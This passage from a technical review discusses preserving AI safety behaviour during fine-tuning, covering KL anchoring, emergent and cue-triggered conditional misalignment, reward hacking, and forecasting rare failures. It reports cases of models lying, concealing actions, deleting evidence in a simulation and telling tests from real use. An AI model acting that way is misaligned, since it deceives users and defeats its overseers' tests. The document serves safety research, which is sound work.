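The conflict is the negative of the cosine similarity between the two directions, so it is largest when learning the task would most directly damage the safe answer. At the start of each pass through the data, DualSelect keeps the top-scoring 10% of safety examples. It also drops some new-task examples that conflict with them, and adds the gradient of the chosen safety examples to every update. This raises the probability of the safe answers, as ordinary training on them would, though the researchers also describe a version that uses KL divergence from the original model.

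On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DualSelect selected different anchor examples for different batches of new data. The researchers measured KL divergence from the original model on safety prompts that had not been used in training or selection. DualSelect's examples reduced the divergence by a median of 0.046 nats, compared with 0.025 for a fixed set. This is direct evidence that a better choice of anchors preserves outputs on inputs outside the anchor set.

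They also held the new-task examples fixed and changed only how they chose the safety examples. A judge model compared each version's answers with those of an ordinary fine-tuned model, so a score of 50% would mean no improvement. Random safety examples scored 80.8%, the best fixed set 84.5% and DualSelect 88.0%. Random examples did fairly well, but these runs used new-task examples that DualSelect had already filtered. Using the whole pool of safety examples was worse than using the best tenth, and so was using too few.

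DualSelect has an advantage for rare behaviour over rules that keep typical or uncertain examples, which tend to discard a rare request that the original model firmly refuses. Its conflict term uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a gradient, so the term can be high even when a firm refusal currently produces only a small gradient. Like Zhuo and colleagues' selection rule, though, DualSelect can't help if the pool contains no request resembling the manager's.

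### Drift outside the anchor set

*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) controls drift by choosing the new training data. It uses the Fisher matrix from the earlier analysis of small updates to estimate which weight changes would most affect the outputs on a set of reference prompts. It then selects training examples that teach the task while mostly avoiding those changes.

They also derive a limit on harm from the KL divergence. Let D be the average divergence between the original and updated models on the reference prompts, in nats. Then

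average rise in the probability of a harmful answer ≤ √(D/2)

If D is 0.02, the average probability of a harmful answer can rise by at most 10 percentage points. To guarantee a rise of no more than 1 point, D would have to be 0.0002. As with the other averages, the probability could change far more on a rare kind of prompt.

In experiments with OLMo-2-7B, an open model, predictions from the Fisher matrix agreed well with the measured divergence on held-out reference prompts. Across different limits on drift, the rank correlation between predicted and measured divergence was 0.97 when the model learned medicine and 0.67 when it learned to give emotional support. Reference prompts can therefore indicate how much an update has changed behaviour on similar prompts from the same source.

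Some of the effect carried over to other tests. In the medical experiment, the model's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, stayed above its original level even when the reference prompts came only from other tests. Scores for truthfulness and general knowledge were about the same as with other selection methods. Jung and colleagues warn that a reference set that leaves out some of the behaviour to be preserved may underestimate the true drift.

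SAFE-DRIFT reduced drift partly because the model learned less. In the main medical comparison, the model lost 3.8 points of truthfulness and gained 1.5 points of medical accuracy with SAFE-DRIFT. With random selection, it lost 6.9 points and gained 3.3, so it lost slightly less truthfulness for each point of accuracy gained. When the researchers added a KL penalty to other selection methods, drift also fell, but the model generally learned the new task less well. SAFE-DRIFT looked better on programming, where the model learned nearly as much as with random selection and a measure of stereotyping changed less, but that measure varied a lot between runs.

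A test of one kind of safety can miss changes in another. Elcock and colleagues examined 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, sycophancy and willingness to accept correction. They tested the KL penalty on 112 combinations of model, task and measure. Without a penalty, the measure clearly moved by more than 5 percentage points in 32 combinations. With the strongest penalty, it still did in 13 and clearly stayed within 5 points in 46. The data were too noisy to classify the other 53.

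Stopping training early may be a simpler way to limit some kinds of drift. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models trained on insecure code mastered the task before they became misaligned. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance. But Elcock and colleagues found that in mathematics and programming, substantial drift had often appeared by the time the model learned the task. The results may differ because broad misalignment develops later than other kinds of drift.

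### What the misalignment tests measure

Researchers also disagree about how much the standard tests reveal. Azarbal and colleagues found that mixing in safe examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, while Kaczér and colleagues found that it worked well. Azarbal and colleagues defined misalignment as an alignment score below 80, while Kaczér and colleagues used a threshold of 30.

*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigated such disagreements using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. No single property of the added data explained them. Much of the difference came from the test questions, which are short. Lengthening them substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. A defence that looks effective on a one-line question may therefore look worse, or better, on the long emails that an office assistant handles.

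Differences in the length of training answers can also distort results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, only 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, risky training could make the model misaligned again. Some of the apparent success of added safety data might come from a similar difference in style. A KL penalty on the new training examples is less open to this objection because it adds no new answers for the model to imitate.

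Small rates of misalignment are especially hard to interpret. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) trained models on harmless but unusual preferences. Under the standard test, 5.88% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. Both rates are higher than the 4.01% that Kaczér and colleagues got from insecure code. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model appeared misaligned after training on several ordinary, harmless datasets, but reading the answers by hand cast doubt on that result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour.

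These objections weaken Kaczér and colleagues' result for code more than their other results. Training on secure code gave 1.34% misaligned answers, about a third of the rate for insecure code. Training on good legal, medical and security advice gave at most 0.33%, whereas bad advice gave between 20% and 26%. Something about the harmful advice clearly mattered, and the penalty suppressed most of its effect. Kaczér and colleagues also had a stronger judge model repeat some of the scoring, which changed the scores but not the ranking of the methods.

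It is less certain how far the results extend to other updates. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* found that misalignment appears more readily when the training and test prompts have a similar structure and allow a coherent harmful answer. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in Olmo models trained on different data. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Kaczér and colleagues nevertheless protected the model trained on code with examples chosen using misaligned models that had trained only on legal, medical and security advice.

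These tests count harmful answers to innocent questions, which is also different from the heater company's concern. Rao and colleagues also tried StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. They concluded that emergent misalignment mostly affects answers to harmless questions and leaves responses to harmful ones largely unchanged. Showing that a penalty prevents emergent misalignment therefore doesn't show that it preserves refusals. Good results on innocent questions can also hide conditional misalignment. *ContextLift* (2026) found that a single sentence pointing to the topic of the harmful training data brought back many of the harmful answers.

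## Whether values used only in rare, high-stakes situations can drift

Suppose the heater company draws its anchors at random from everything its staff ask the assistant, and 1 request in 100,000 involves hiding a danger. The original model refuses such requests with 99% probability. After an update, the probability is 1%. The divergence on one of these requests is

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

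This is about 120 times the divergence when a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 90% to 80%. But averaged over all requests, it adds only 0.000045 nats (4.5/100,000) to the penalty. Lowering the probability of "yes" from 90% to 89.7% on every everyday yes-or-no question would add about the same amount.

The penalty could be even smaller if the developer averages it over the tokens of each answer. The first few words may determine whether the answer is a refusal, and both versions would then continue a refusal in much the same way. If the refusal is 200 tokens long and nearly all the divergence comes from one token, the average for that request is about 0.02 nats instead of 4.5.

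These figures assume that requests to hide a danger appear in the anchor set at their true frequency. A random sample of 10,000 requests contains none about 90% of the time, and then the reversal adds nothing. Drawing new anchors at every step helps only a little. With 32 anchors per step, 1,000 steps use 32,000 anchors, which gives a 27% chance of including at least one such request.

### Measured frequencies

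The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, but researchers have measured the frequency of some other serious requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% suggest possible psychosis or mania.

OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change such figures considerably. If 1 message in 10,000 is a real case and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, false alarms outnumber real cases by about ten to one.

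*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) looked for conflicts between values in 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model classified 92 of the requests as seeking advice, and 23 of those as involving a conflict. The search covered only requests for advice, so it would have missed the manager's request, which looks like an editing task.

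The table shows what these frequencies would mean for a random sample of 10,000 anchors.

| Situation | Share of requests or messages | Expected number in the sample | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| value conflict in a request for advice | 0.23% | 23 | almost zero |
| signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 5 | 0.7% |
| heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% | 3 | 5% |
| possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 1 | 37% |
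| request to hide a danger (assumed) | 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% |

A large random sample would therefore include some serious situations, though five messages cannot represent all the ways people express suicidal thoughts. The figures are also for public chatbots, and an office assistant at a heater company would receive a different mix of messages.

How common a situation is also depends on how broadly one describes it. Requests to hide a fatal defect are very rare, but requests in which honesty has a small drawback are common. For example, a manager might ask for a letter explaining a late delivery that was the company's own fault. Such letters could keep the model's refusal to hide a fatal defect from drifting if the model handles both kinds of request in the same way.

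### Shared mechanisms and particular cues

One hypothesis is that the value depends on internal processes that common situations also use. The assistant might refuse to mislead the regulator because of the same processes that keep it from inventing an excuse in the delivery letter. It would then be hard for an update to remove the refusal without also changing the probabilities of at least some words in the letters, and a penalty on the letters would resist that change. If this hypothesis is right, drift in rare situations should come with measurable divergence on common ones, and anchoring on everyday work should preserve refusals equally well for heaters, medicines and bridges.

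Alternatively, the refusal might depend on particular cues, such as the word "regulator" or an openly stated wish to deceive. Everyday work would seldom activate the processes that respond to those cues, so they could change while every letter stayed the same. In that case, only anchors containing the cues would protect the refusal. The model would probably also be inconsistent, still refusing to hide a defect in a medicine but agreeing to hide one in a heater, or changing its answer when the user rewords the request.

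A single model could combine the two, with a general tendency towards honesty and a stronger response to certain cues. Emergent misalignment suggests that some machinery is shared, as does the success of Kaczér and colleagues' penalty against it. But they did not test for behaviour that appears only with certain cues.

### What could change a value that training never uses

A value drifts only if training pushes it in a direction the penalty does not constrain, so the risk is greatest when the new examples affect the processes behind the refusal and the anchors do not. For example, training the assistant to edit technical reports exactly as instructed could create this risk if the anchors are all letters and meeting summaries.

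Training examples that look harmless can also change how a model behaves in situations they don't cover. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models to respond to requests for a bird's name with names that were current in 1838 but are no longer used. Under some conditions, the models then answered general questions as if they were living in the 19th century, even though no training example mentioned the subjects of those questions.

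Commercial training has also produced dishonest habits that nobody intended. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. The later GPT-5.4 did this in about 35 of every 100,000 sampled responses. The deception is minor, but it shows that training can create such a habit without any examples chosen to teach it.

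### Misalignment behind a cue

The closest evidence on whether a value can change in a way that shows only when a cue is present comes from Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Conditional misalignment*, is named for harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains certain cues. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. They asked the questions both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, which made the prompt resemble the insecure-code examples.

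| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, standard test | GPT-4o, code formatting | GPT-4.1, standard test | GPT-4.1, code formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The percentages are shares of misaligned answers. With the code formatting, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and lied about subjects unrelated to programming. Some misalignment remained with this formatting even when insecure code made up only 5% of the training data. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, showed the same pattern after training on insecure code and on bad security advice.

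The harmful and harmless examples in this experiment looked very different, but Dubiński and colleagues also tested a mixture in which they were nearly alike. They generated recipes and put a poisonous ingredient in every fish dish but in none of the others. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were. The model's score on a standard test of truthfulness did not fall.

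Like a set of everyday anchors, the harmless recipes showed the model how to behave in many similar situations, but none of them contained fish. The model learned to behave well in the situations the recipes covered and badly in the ones they left out.

Training on harmless chat after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. With the code formatting, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, and nearly all of those were to two of the eight questions. The later training therefore removed most of the conditional misalignment too.

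Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic found a larger gap in a more realistic setting in 2025. Their models had learned reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended) and had become misaligned more generally. The researchers then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, with prompts that resembled ordinary chat. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent using software tools.

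### How far this evidence applies to anchoring

These experiments tested mixing in harmless data and training on harmless data afterwards. None used a KL penalty, which Dubiński and colleagues explicitly left out of their study. In the insecure-code mixture, however, GPT-4.1 had written all the harmless answers, so when GPT-4.1 itself was trained on them, it was learning to reproduce its own earlier outputs. This is close to output anchoring with one sampled answer per prompt, but it did not prevent conditional misalignment.

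A penalty computed on the new training examples, like the one Kaczér and colleagues tested, would apply to prompts that contain the cue. It might therefore work better than a penalty computed on ordinary chat, but it might also interfere more with learning the new task.

The researchers also pushed the models unusually hard toward misalignment. They chose training examples because they cause misalignment, and often used thousands of them. The heater company would not deliberately train its assistant on poisonous recipes. These experiments show that a model can behave well on everyday prompts and badly when a cue is present, but not how often ordinary updates produce such a model.

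These studies also examine how a bad behaviour is created more than how a good one is lost. If the assistant's refusal to hide defects already depends on certain cues, an update might weaken it by changing how the assistant responds to those cues. That could take less training than creating a new harmful tendency, though none of the studies measured this.

### When harmless examples strengthen the cue

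Everyday anchors might even cause a conditional change, rather than just fail to prevent it. Clarke and colleagues found that adding harmless examples can have this effect. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking with a system prompt telling it that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when tested with the same prompt, about as often as the original model.

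They then made 80% of the training set harmless, using the original model's answers under an ordinary system prompt. The rate rose to 15.7% with the grading-script prompt but did not change with the ordinary prompt, so a test on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the problem.

In another experiment, the original model, instructed to answer only in German, continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. After training on 5,000 of these lists, a copy of the model without the instruction never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and still answered everyone else in English.

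Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. As a simple case, suppose a trait's strength is a weighted sum of two features, the task and the cue, and the task feature is larger. An example with both features is (3, 1), and an unrelated question with only the cue is (0, 1).

The training examples require an output of 1 on the input (3, 1). The smallest weights that produce it are 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the cue, since 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. Most of the trait therefore depends on the task, and an unrelated question with the cue produces an output of only 0.1.

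If we add harmless examples of the same task without the cue, (3, 0), whose output must be 0, the task weight has to fall to 0 and the cue weight to rise to 1.

| Training data | Task weight | Cue weight | Unrelated question with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| examples with the trait only | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| the same, plus harmless examples | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This also happened in the earlier example with three weights, where anchoring increased the change on an uncovered input. A penalty on harmless examples of the task could move the weights in the same way, because it would also hold the output on (3, 0) at its old value.

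The effect was strongest when the harmless examples closely matched the training task and format but lacked the cue. Adding unrelated instructions and answers instead weakened the trait. The heater company's riskier anchors might therefore be those most like the update, such as routine edits of technical reports that never mention a danger. However, the experiments used ordinary training on sampled answers, so a penalty on full probabilities might behave differently.

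A model can learn to link misaligned behavior to a cue even when its training data includes no harmless examples. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes training three open models only on harmful examples that all contained a cue. Between 12.2% and 22.8% of the models' later answers were misaligned when the cue was present, compared with at most 1.0% when it was absent. Rewording the cue did not remove the effect, so the models had learned to respond to its meaning.

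Almost any constant feature of the training data can become such a cue. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that when models were trained with an irrelevant system prompt, such as a sentence about the planet Venus, the learned trait sometimes did not appear without that prompt. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rewordings often made the trait more general again. The results varied between experiments, most of which used only one training run for each condition.

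The same could happen to a behaviour that anchoring is meant to preserve, as Nief and colleagues' experiments also suggested. Varying the system prompt and the wording of the anchors would probably make the protection apply more broadly.

### Errors that training can and cannot correct

Whether a gap in the anchors matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes situations. In a low-stakes situation, a small number of decisions never matters much. If the inputs change and the model begins to make mistakes, the developer can collect examples of the new inputs and retrain the model before the harm becomes serious.

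Under idealised conditions, the total loss compared with a well-behaved model grows roughly as

ρ · k · √T

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that any one decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions the model makes before retraining takes effect. Suppose ρ is 1 and k is 100. Over a million decisions, the total is about 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it falls to 0.01 per decision. Mathematicians can prove such limits for simple learning problems but not for neural networks in general, though Christiano expects something similar to hold.

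A distillation penalty suits situations like this because an average is a sensible measure when every error is small. If an update makes the assistant's letters slightly too blunt, staff complain and the company corrects the next version. Many small errors can still add up to serious harm if people don't recognise them as errors.

In a high-stakes situation, one decision can cause harm that no later training can undo, so ρ is very large and the limit is of no use. If the assistant conceals the heater defect, more customers may die before anyone finds out. The company may also never get the feedback it needs to correct the model, because the manager is satisfied with the edited report.

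Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon in current use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 actions that AI agents took through software tools, with each action seen in isolation. Of these, 0.8% appeared irreversible. In 73% of cases, a person seemed to be involved in some way.

Such figures are only a rough guide to stakes. Emailing a customer counts as irreversible, although most such emails matter little. Rewording a test report would probably count as reversible, since the company could restore the old text, but the harm begins when the regulator relies on the new text. Human approval would not help either if the manager who asked for the edit is the one who approves it.

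### Writing high-stakes anchors

The obvious remedy is to write examples of requests to hide dangers and include them in the anchor set far more often than they naturally occur. If they make up 1% of the anchors, reversing the refusal adds 0.045 nats to the average penalty, 1,000 times as much as before.

This prevents a reversal much better than it prevents a gradual weakening. If the probability of refusal falls from 99% to 98%, the model agrees to hide dangers twice as often, but the divergence on each request is only about 0.003 nats. If such requests make up 1% of the anchors, the average divergence rises by 0.00003 nats. A developer who cares about this difference could give these anchors more weight or match raw scores, as Wen and colleagues did with images.

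The developer also has to check what the reference model does. GPT-4.1 deleted the evidence in every run of Rivasseau's simulation, and a penalty would preserve that behaviour just as it would preserve a refusal. For requests that the reference model handles badly, the developer needs correct answers from another source.

A harder problem is that invented requests may not look like real ones. Williams and colleagues gave a GPT-5.2 model complete records of conversations and tasks and asked it to identify those that came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. If the heater company's anchors contain similar signs, the penalty might preserve refusals in situations that look like tests but let them change in real office work.

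The developer could reduce this risk by starting from real conversations. For example, it could take a long exchange in which a manager edits a report and change only the facts needed to make the edit dangerous. For tasks that involve software tools, the developer also has to imitate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues had a language model do this using the original conversation, the program files and past tool responses. When a second model tried to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without the extra material.

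Even realistic anchors can omit the cue that triggers a behavior. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to adopt Adolf Hitler's persona under a system prompt telling it to play an unexpected character. A prompt telling it never to play an unexpected character could also bring back the persona, as could some prompts that shared only a few words with the original. A developer could not easily have guessed these cues. Choosing anchors is harder still because examples on one topic may not protect another, as Azarbal and colleagues found.

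The penalty does not require the developer to guess the exact request. A set of requests that combines different products, reasons, users and degrees of openness might cover enough, and the developer can test whether it does.

### Testing on categories left out of the anchors

A developer can test whether anchoring on some subjects protects others by withholding one subject at a time. With requests to hide dangers in heaters, medicines, bridges and food, the developer would anchor on three of the subjects, apply the update and measure refusals on the fourth. Repeating this for each subject would show how well protection carries over. Testing the updated model only on subjects used for anchoring would reveal little about this.

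The results need to be compared with those from an update that used only everyday anchors. If refusals persist after both updates, the high-stakes anchors may have been unnecessary. If refusals persist only when their subject is in the anchor set, the value depends on cues specific to that subject. If refusals fail after both updates but results are good on the subjects that were in the anchor set, that would also suggest the value depends on subject-specific cues.

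The developer could also withhold categories that aren't based on subject, such as all requests in which the user gives a sympathetic reason, that arrive late in a long conversation, or that look like routine editing. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest giving priority to features of the new training data. For example, if the update consists of technical reports in a particular template, the withheld tests should include that template.

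A clean result from many trials can be less informative than it seems. If a model refuses in all of 3,000 independent trials, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. This follows from solving

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.001. The result applies only to the distribution from which the developer drew the trials. If those trials were ordinary office requests, and 1 in 100,000 such requests involves hiding a danger, there is a 97% chance that none of the 3,000 did.

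Each trial also has to use an independently chosen scenario. Collecting 100 answers to each of 30 scenarios provides good information about those scenarios but much less about others. If none of 30 randomly chosen scenarios causes a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of all scenarios do.

In the fish recipe example, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight ordinary questions, each asked 100 times, but 8.7% of its answers to the question about a fishing trip were misaligned. If the 800 answers to the ordinary questions had been independent samples of its answers to everything people might ask, they would have implied a failure rate below 0.4%.

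### Forecasting rare failures

Measuring probabilities instead of counting failures gives a developer more information from the same tests. In a single trial, a model that refuses a request 9,999 times out of 10,000 will almost always look the same as one that never fails to refuse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 313 harmful questions. When they took only the most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions.

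Their method estimates such probabilities without taking 10,000 samples. It alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from this altered version and corrects for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000 of an answer. The method matched ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

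A developer could apply this to the reference model and the updated model to see whether a rare failure has become more likely, even if neither fails in ordinary testing. But the estimate is for one wording of one request, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings could change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst result among many requests by testing a smaller number. They measure how likely each test request is to produce the harmful behaviour, then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it. On this curve, −ln p, where p is the probability for the worst request, falls by a constant factor each time the number of requests increases tenfold.

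For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a failure probability p of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has a failure probability of 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. If it changes by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be 5.18 for the worst in 10,000 and 3.89 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%.

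When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tested, the method underestimated the worst probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

These forecasts assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. They can show that a failure becomes likely as the number of similar requests grows. But the curve depends on the ten worst requests in the test set, and if none of them contains the relevant cue, it can't show what happens when the cue appears. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show the extreme part of the distribution.

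In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) searched for rare failures in stages. They generated random prompts, kept those that produced the most extreme responses, and searched for more prompts whose responses were at least as extreme. If each stage keeps the top 10%, three stages reach the most extreme 0.1%. They used as few as 200 evaluations and needed no access to the model's internals.

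Eshra and colleagues tested for excessively long and repetitive answers, which are easier to score than dishonesty. The prompts came from a mathematical procedure based on a language model, and changing that model substantially changed the estimated probabilities. They therefore present the probabilities as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often failures occur in real use.

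Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave in real use. They took people's conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed its last response and had the new model write a replacement. They then counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. When the true rate later changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for the calculator habit, which was 21 times as common as forecast, mainly because the simulation did not match the real system closely enough.

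The heater company could use the same method before each update, replaying recent office conversations through both versions of its assistant. This would be a good check on common behaviour, but like the anchors, it could miss rare cases. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting the estimated rates, but this requires some idea of where the failures will be. They also warn that old conversations may not reveal failures that arise from abilities only the new model has.
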